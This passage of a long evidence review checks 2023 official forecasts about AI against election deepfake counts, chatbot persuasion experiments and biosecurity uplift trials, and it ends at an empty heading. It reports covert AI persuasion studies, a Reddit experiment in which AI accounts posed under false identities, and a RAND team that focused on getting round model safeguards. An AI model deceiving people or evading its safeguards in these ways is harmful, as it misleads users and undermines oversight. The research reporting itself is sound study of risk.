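A count of fakes is good evidence about the widely seen ones, since a journalist or fact-checker will eventually come across a video with millions of views. Even if the Turing Institute missed half of the viral fakes in the British election, the total would be only about 32.

The counts are much worse evidence about private messages, local elections and AI-written text. Researchers can't search private messages on WhatsApp, where many people in India and Brazil get political news. Local elections have fewer fact-checkers, and Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, thought that false material was more likely to affect results there, partly because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates. AI-written text is hard to detect, because a hundred comments written by an LLM look much like comments written by the person who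 posted them.

Some fakes also go unrecognised. In the experiment behind CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, people did little better than chance at telling real images, audio and video from synthetic ones. Fact-checkers have more time and better tools, but they usually examine an item only after someone suspects it is fake.

Errors run the other way too. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one of the "AI" videos in WIRED's database actually starred a hired actor.

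### Trust, and the liar's dividend

A slow loss of trust is the hardest harm to detect by counting. In a survey of eight countries quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic (Yet)*, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. In another survey, which Gilbert + Tobin cite, 48% of Americans felt that political deepfakes had influenced how they would vote. That figure is hard to believe as a measure of influence, because the researchers found so few deepfakes and people are bad at knowing what changed their minds. It is better evidence of how much people had heard about deepfakes.

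Worry about AI fakes also causes harm. During the British election, people accused a real Reform UK candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse as a result. After Biden announced that he was leaving the presidential race, some viewers claimed the broadcast was fake, citing his skin colour.

Politicians can exploit this kind of doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that legal scholars named the "liar's dividend". The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real scandals. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised, but only when the scandal was reported in text rather than video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022,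 before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now be less effective against false denials.

Polls don't suggest that AI has had a clear effect on trust in government. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the federal government most of the time was 16% in 2023, 22% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. Trust was already very low before ChatGPT, and changes of a few points can easily come from the economy or from which party is in power. Bridgman, Phillips and colleagues report in *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* that Canadians' trust in the electoral process stayed relatively strong in 2025, though claims of systematic fraud gained ground late in the campaign.

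### How much of the internet is made by AI?

The British officials predicted that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026. A much bolder forecast, that up to 90% of online content might be synthetic by then, was already circulating. O'Reilly's *The Impact of Synthetic Content* attributes it to Europol.

The best measurements are of web articles. The marketing company Graphite used AI-detection software to check 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. By late 2024 AI was writing about half of the new ones, and the share then stopped rising. Another marketing company, Ahrefs, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found some AI-written text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. The two results differ mostly because of how AI writing is defined, since a page that a person wrote and an LLM tidied up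 counts as AI-written under some definitions but not others. Detectors also make mistakes, especially on text that someone has edited.

The AI-generated share is different for what people actually read, as Graphite found that humans wrote 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Nobody has a good figure for the AI-generated share of all social media posts or of video viewing time, and video generators are improving so fast that a figure from 2025 would already be out of date.

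### How much political harm?

Stockwell found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. His reasons were that there were few of them compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed them mostly agreed with them already. A few dozen viral fakes would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to change a national result among many millions of voters. Measuring how persuasive AI is requires experiments, but the counts already make a large effect on the 2024 elections unlikely. They don't rule out an effect in a very close or local race.

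The clearest harm was to individuals. In Britain, people made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said they felt distressed or sick. This abuse may discourage women from standing for office, though vote counts don't reflect the harm. The 2023 predictions about elections focused on deceived voters and included little about the people depicted in the fakes.

### Canada's election, and two verdicts

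The Communications Security Establishment's prediction about foreign adversaries and hacktivists can be checked against Canada's election of 28 April 2025, which officials watched unusually closely. A government task force on election threats produced 31 situation reports in about six weeks.

Foreign states did interfere in Canada's 2025 election. The Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* describes a Chinese operation on the messaging app WeChat that spread contrasting stories about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, and drew high engagement. Another Chinese operation targeted Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate for whose arrest the authorities had offered a reward. A network of websites recycled stories from Russian state media but had few readers, though such sites could still matter if chatbots absorb their text. Senior officials concluded that none of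 this had a material effect on the election, and CP24's *Instances of foreign election interference observed but didn't impact 2025 vote* (2025) reported the same conclusion.

There were also plenty of AI fakes. Bridgman and colleagues found deepfakes, automated accounts and fake news stories that imitated the broadcasters CBC and CTV, while DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) described AI-generated spam. But much of this content was meant to make money. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that one Facebook page spent about C$1,000 on five French-language adverts featuring a deepfake of Carney, and that they got up to 10,000 views in a few hours. Similar adverts led to sites that asked for people's financial details.

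The election saw both foreign interference and AI fakes, but the prediction requires that the interference used AI. David Morrison, a senior official who sat on the panel that oversaw the election's security, told a parliamentary committee in early 2026 that neither the panel nor the task force had observed any significant use of AI to interfere (reported by Global News). That doesn't rule out small attempts. If the people behind the WeChat accounts used an LLM to draft a few posts, the prediction came true, but probably nobody outside the operation could tell.

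Donald Trump has repeatedly shared AI-made content depicting American control of Canada, and Bridgman and colleagues found that American talk of annexation affected how millions of Canadians intended to vote. But counting Trump would credit the agency with something it clearly did not foresee, because its 2023 report named Russia and China as the main threats and described the United States as an ally.

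| Prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Synthetic media could comprise a large proportion of online content by 2026 | large on every reasonable measure by the start of 2026: not supported | large on at least one measure by the end of 2026: supported | partly borne out |
| 10. Foreign adversaries or hacktivists very likely to use generative AI to influence Canadian voters | an identified operation made significant use of AI: contradicted | any attempt with AI before the vote, however small: undecided | cannot be settled |

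Prediction 9 passes the lenient test only if "synthetic media" includes text, because the supporting evidence is that about half of new web articles are AI-written. The UK Government explained the term as "deepfakes" in the same paragraph as the prediction, so officials may have meant only realistic fake images, audio and video. There is no good evidence that these had become a large share of anything by the start of 2026.

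Prediction 10 looks more likely wrong than right. Officials were looking for AI-assisted interference, had told the public to expect it, and saw none worth reporting. At the midpoint of 82%, the agency's squared gap is 0.03 if some foreign group did use AI on Canadian voters and 0.67 if none did. Of the eight predictions with official terms, only the four "almost certain" ones could score worse than 0.67. The agency was more cautious about predicting damage. In its 2025 update, the Communications Security Establishment thought it very unlikely that disinformation or AI-enabled activity would fundamentally undermine the election, and neither did.

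## Experiments on whether AI changes political opinions

In prediction 8, the UK Government wrote that people could use generative AI to increase the "scale, persuasiveness and frequency" of disinformation. Researchers can estimate the scale by counting election fakes, but they need experiments to find out whether AI changes people's minds.

Most of these experiments follow the same design. People rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree with a political statement. A computer then randomly assigns them to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which has no conversation or chats about something non-political. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and in some experiments they rate it a third time weeks or months later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation probably caused a gap between their final ratings.

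A 10-point effect on this scale means the average rating ended up 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides. Other researchers report the percentage of people who support a policy, which isn't directly comparable with these point effects.

### Facts, true and false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in tests of 19 LLMs on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by an LLM. Talking to the same model was 41 to 52% more persuasive, which puts the effect of the written message at about 7 points. The written-message figure is more relevant to most propaganda, but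 it is probably still too high, because people scrolling through social media can ignore a post.

The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A propagandist banned by the big AI companies could therefore still have a persuasive chatbot.

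The more persuasive chatbots were less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on facts. They estimated that a chatbot combining every technique that increased persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

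Inventing information didn't clearly make the model less persuasive either, which matters more for disinformation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with chatbots about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The chatbots could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try.

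In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried the same fact-heavy instruction on four models and found no overall gain in persuasiveness. GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, with its effect falling from 17 percentage points to 13.

### Chatbots against adverts, canvassers and debaters

Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments with 19,145 people in all. In the first, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3. The typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the AI, so the chatbots may have had a larger effect partly because people spent more time with them.

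Chatbots move opinions about candidates less than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of an average political advert, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

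*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had a strong incentive to win, including cash prizes of up to £1,000. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human. The table covers the experiments on policy opinions.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
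|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. An AI has little chance to use this advantage in an influence operation that posts short comments.

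In a separate experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the result may not apply to larger donations because the sums were so small.

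### Hyper-targeted content

The UK Government also wrote that AI could generate "hyper-targeted content with unprecedented scale and sophistication". Gizmodo reported in *AI Could Generate Bespoke, Personalized Disinformation Campaigns* that British officials worried AI systems would produce "bespoke" messages for individuals, learn from millions of interactions and get better at manipulation. The claim about targeting needs to be tested separately, because AI could be persuasive without tailoring its arguments to anyone.

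In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial rating and reasons for it, and gave others nine personal and political details as well, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found little evidence that targeted messages worked much better than a single generic one.

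Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The findings may conflict because a chatbot already responds to what a person says, so a file of personal details adds little. But that can't explain Argyle's result, which includes messages without any conversation. On the current evidence, tailoring probably helps a little, but much less than people feared.

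The officials were closer to the truth about AI learning from its interactions. Training on earlier conversations made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, about five times the gain from personalisation, but it added less than 1 point for commercial models. Choosing whom to talk to may also matter more than tailoring the message. People who initially disagreed with a statement moved by 15.2 points, partly because they had more room to move.

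### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in the Lin experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A propagandist would usually prefer to hide that intent.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved it by the equivalent of 21 points.

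The gap is smaller on the other measure, where the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a roughly tenfold difference. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's opinions are. Covert persuasion may have been weak because the arguments were too subtle, or because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A real propagandist would face both problems too.

Still, 1 point could matter if it applied to enough people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Whoever controls a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might therefore gain real influence by secretly changing its instructions. But the propagandists in the 2023 warnings did not control such a chatbot, and an AI company that tried this would risk being caught.

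### Why there is so little sign of this in elections

A voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate steps. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), most experiments skip the first step by forcing people to see the message, and they ignore whether people consider AI campaigning legitimate.

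During the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns tried AI text conversations to hear from more voters and to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. At that rate, even if everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, about the average for AI in the contest with human persuaders, the average shift among all targeted voters would be only 0.22 points. If only a fifth of those who replied stayed long enough to be persuaded, it would be 0.04 points.

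Reaching people also costs money, which reduces AI's price advantage. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving would be useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

In a September 2026 survey cited in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), 11% of registered US voters said they used chatbots for election information. But when a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate, the chatbot normally hasn't been instructed to argue for that candidate.

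Rival messages can also cancel each other out. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of chatbots that had promoted conspiracy theories. If two campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same voters, neither gains much. The messages cancel out less when one side uses AI far more than the other, or when people hear only one side.

The effects also fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in spring would therefore do little for a candidate in November, but one the night before the vote might keep much more of its effect.

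Tadepalli takes the midterms as evidence that AI persuasion didn't work. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because seeing an AI-generated advert is different from having a conversation with an AI, and the polls would already include anyone persuaded before the pollsters called. A half-point effect would also be undetectable given a four-point polling error. The election results make a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

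The best evidence of strong persuasion outside a paid survey comes from Reddit. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts did better than about 98% of real users, and that some used false identities, such as a trauma counsellor. The deception makes the experiment more like real propaganda, but the forum's users, unlike most voters, had asked for opposing arguments.

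### Prediction 8 in three parts

The officials wrote "can", so on the lenient reading the prediction was right if AI could demonstrably do what they described by the end of 2025. On the strict reading, propagandists must have achieved it by the end of 2024. The claim about targeting comes from the sentence after prediction 8, so it gets a separate verdict.

| Claim | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Verdict |
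|---|---|---|---|
| Greater scale and frequency | propagandists used AI to produce more: supported | AI could do this: supported | borne out |
| Greater persuasiveness | propagandists' material became more persuasive: no good evidence | AI could do this: supported | partly borne out |
| Hyper-targeted content | propagandists used it and gained from the tailoring: no good evidence | AI could tailor messages in bulk: supported | partly borne out |

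Prediction 8 as a whole is therefore partly borne out. Investigators found that AI made influence operations larger and faster but not noticeably more sophisticated. This fits the experiments, because chatbots are most persuasive in long conversations with people willing to listen, and most of the operations that companies caught posted to strangers. The verdict on targeting is generous, because AI could write a different message for every voter long before anyone had shown that this was worth the effort.

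## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Predictions 13 and 14 are about whether AI can supply the expertise for making a biological weapon. Researchers test this by giving one group of people an LLM and the internet, and another group only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is called the uplift.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute, such as writing a plan, answering test questions or doing harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. A plan can score well even if its author could never carry it out. In the laboratory trials, the organisers supply the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to get.

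### The first trials, 2023 and 2024

In the RAND Corporation's 2023 planning exercise, teams with an LLM did no better on the science than teams with only the internet, but Casagrande reported that they planned the operational side of an attack significantly better. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) still found no significant difference in how viable the plans were overall. On a nine-point scale, plans made with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average, according to AI CERTs. If LLMs made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear 64% of the time. The highest-scoring team had concentrated on getting round the models' safeguards, which hints that refusals held other teams back, though one team isn't much evidence.

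OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 students and 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience. Each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the trial was so small that it could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

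The experts may have gained more than the students because AI helps trained people more, or because the students' version of GPT-4 could refuse to answer dangerous questions. OpenAI gave the experts a special version that answered them. Neither version could browse the web or run code, so the trial may understate what GPT-4 could do with those tools.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial in which eight people did fairly basic tasks in a real laboratory. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence that the model helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for the model to improve results.

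### Stronger models, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's later planning trials had clearer results. In March 2025 the company reported that beginners with Claude did somewhat better than those without it, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. It then tested the Claude 4 models, which it released that May. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using a model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts scored the plans made with Claude much higher and found far fewer critical failures in them.

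Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's result, because models had improved greatly since 2023. That improvement probably explains most of the difference in results, but the trials also differed because RAND's teams had to use models that sometimes refused requests.

Anthropic also tested people with more training. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 reported in late 2025, PhD-level biologists who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written planning task as those who had only the internet. In a 2026 trial of 33 PhD-level biologists, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it, but even the best plans were not fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own products in all these trials.

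The next laboratory trial was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

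After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the internet group, but its description of who succeeded accounts for only two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals don't show what people could do alone. The researchers' observations are more useful. In early sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

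The largest gains came from written tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners questions from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Beginners with LLMs did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks. On one set of practical virology questions, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for the internet-only group and 22% for experts without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question, so they may have been more rushed than the beginners.

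In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with LLMs, an increase of about three and a half times. The researchers concluded that LLMs made beginners 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and these rose about fourfold.

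On the eighth benchmark, people with LLMs scored slightly lower, at 53% against 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task and suspect this removed most of the advantage of having an LLM. If so, much of what LLMs contribute on written tests is finding the right source. But an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that benchmark.

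### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the most important trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

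The LLM group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants knew only what they had to produce. They had to work out the procedure themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

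The trial had five tasks. The researchers called three of them the core sequence because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Active Site published the success rates for each task.

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
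|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with LLMs completed the core sequence, compared with five people without them. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without them, is 0.79. Taken at face value, this means LLMs reduced the chance of success by about a fifth.

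But the trial is compatible with much larger effects in either direction. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both LLMs halving the success rate (0.5) and LLMs doubling it (2). The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 and LLMs would have seemed to help.

The researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group would complete the core sequence, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. Far fewer succeeded, and the researchers calculated that at these lower rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that LLMs made no difference, though it is fairly good evidence against a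 very large effect, such as a fourfold increase. The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it.

More people succeeded at single tasks, and those results mostly favour LLMs. People with LLMs were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Chance alone would produce a gap in success rates that large in the LLM group's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant (80% with LLMs against 63% without). However, the researchers tested several tasks, so one result near the threshold is not surprising.

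Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps. In 21 of them, more people succeeded with LLMs than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails at an early step can't complete the later ones. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, with a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. This suggests that the LLMs of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little in the laboratory.

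A person who completed the core sequence would still be far from having a weapon. The researchers supplied the materials, simplified some tasks and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies support, but no funder had authority over how the trial was run.

### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

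LLMs more than tripled accuracy in Zhang's study but made little difference in Active Site's. Participants in both studies used many of the same models, so different models can't explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

The usual explanation is that lab work depends on hands-on skills, such as keeping samples sterile or recognising unhealthy cells, which people learn mostly by watching and practising. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because a video can show a technique.

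*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people exaggerate this obstacle by treating very different skills as one. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Active Site's results partly support this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but fewer than one in five assembled the DNA.

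Many of the failures at assembling DNA began at the computer, where people had to choose the right components and method before doing any physical work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of Active Site's LLM group. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having made the right choice. But many had requested several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people tried something that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

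This raises the success rate for the hands-on part of the task from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The 41% may be too high, because people careful enough to choose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, lack of manual skill can't explain why people failed at something that could never have worked. The LLMs often gave them wrong advice, and a beginner has little basis for doubting a confident answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift, even if people's laboratory skills were no better.

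The third reason for the gap is that beginners ask bad questions. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the details that matter, while a beginner may not know which details those are. In Zhang's study, LLMs working alone often did better than beginners using LLMs, so the beginners were not getting answers that the models could give. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one.

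AI systems also have trouble with real laboratory evidence when no person is involved. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for a correct decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) suggests that older tests missed such weaknesses because their images and charts came from published papers, which leave out most of the failed experiments and ambiguous results that scientists deal with every day.

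### Trained people may matter more

All three reasons why LLMs did so little for Active Site's beginners apply less to people with laboratory training, who have the manual skills, know what to ask and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help to experts matters more for this reason, and that AI would make experts dangerous before it made novices dangerous. The users in Anthropic's biological cases were all trained scientists.

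The opposite argument is that trained people need less help from AI and are far fewer than untrained people. But Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022 alone, so trained people are not rare. Even an expert in one part of the work is a beginner in others. Casagrande's team found in 2023 that models could help an experienced scientist with stages of an attack that no scientific training covers.

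The written trials support the concern, since the PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's trial gained a lot from AI. But no public trial has measured how much AI helps trained people in a laboratory. One of the people behind the Active Site trial wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that it is harder to recruit teams of experts than students, and harder to define success in original research than in a standard procedure. The beginners' trial alone cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

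*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of the newest tests, which OpenAI reported in November: predicting the results of unpublished experiments, inventing methods for computational biology and carrying out simulated laboratory work. These tests measure what the model can do by itself, which will matter more as laboratories automate. They still don't measure how much a model helps a trained person do real laboratory work.

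### When developers stopped ruling it out

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Automatic filters checked users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would give real help to people with a basic scientific education, though it had not concluded that the model was dangerous.

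In July 2025, OpenAI similarly classified ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's safety framework defines "High" as the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI also called its decision a precaution and had no definitive proof that the product had reached that level.

Both companies had changed the burden of proof. In earlier years they could release a model without such safeguards because it did worse than experts on biology tests. By 2025 the best models were beating the experts, so the companies could no longer use those tests to show that a model was safe. Active Site's trial, which included Opus 4 without its filters, later found no significant uplift. The precaution may still have been justified, because the result was compatible with a doubling of the success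 rate. Waiting for a clear answer would also have been slow. METR's post recommends building safeguards before a trial proves they are necessary, because filters take months to develop.

The two decisions came almost exactly two years after Amodei's testimony, at the start of the period he had named. They moderately support his forecast about capability, because being unable to rule something out is much weaker evidence than finding it. Amodei runs one of the two companies, so OpenAI's decision is better evidence, since a competitor had no reason to prove him right.

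The same safeguards make his warning about harm much harder to test, because the warning applied only if developers did not install appropriate guardrails. Since May 2025, anyone who asked Anthropic's strongest models for this kind of help has had to get past the filters. Trials with the filters switched off can show only what a model can provide, not what real attackers would have done with it.

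But the guardrails were far from complete. In September 2025 Anthropic was still applying the new filters only to its Opus 4 models. In Zhang's study, 90% of the people with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, which suggests that most leading models in 2025 freely discussed biology with dangerous uses. It doesn't mean that 90% could have got help with a weapon, because many of them were answering test questions that a filter might reasonably allow.

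The biggest gap in protection is models with openly published weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because users can remove their safeguards. These models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones. If they are less than a year behind, by the middle of 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as Opus 4 and run it without filters. For those models, Amodei's condition was met and his warning about harm is getting a real test, though a year or so without a known attack proves very little.

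The spread of capable models also changes what uplift means, because a new model can now be compared with existing models instead of with the internet alone. Only one new trial with human participants seems to have appeared since mid-2026, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. A small number of novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, with no laboratory work. Those using Reflection's new model, Beam, scored lower than those using a rival model, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to decide whether releasing Beam makes matters worse. But a company can pass such a test even if both models give far more help than the internet does. If every developer uses the latest rival as its baseline, the total risk can keep rising without any single release seeming to add to it.

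### Verdicts on predictions 13 and 14

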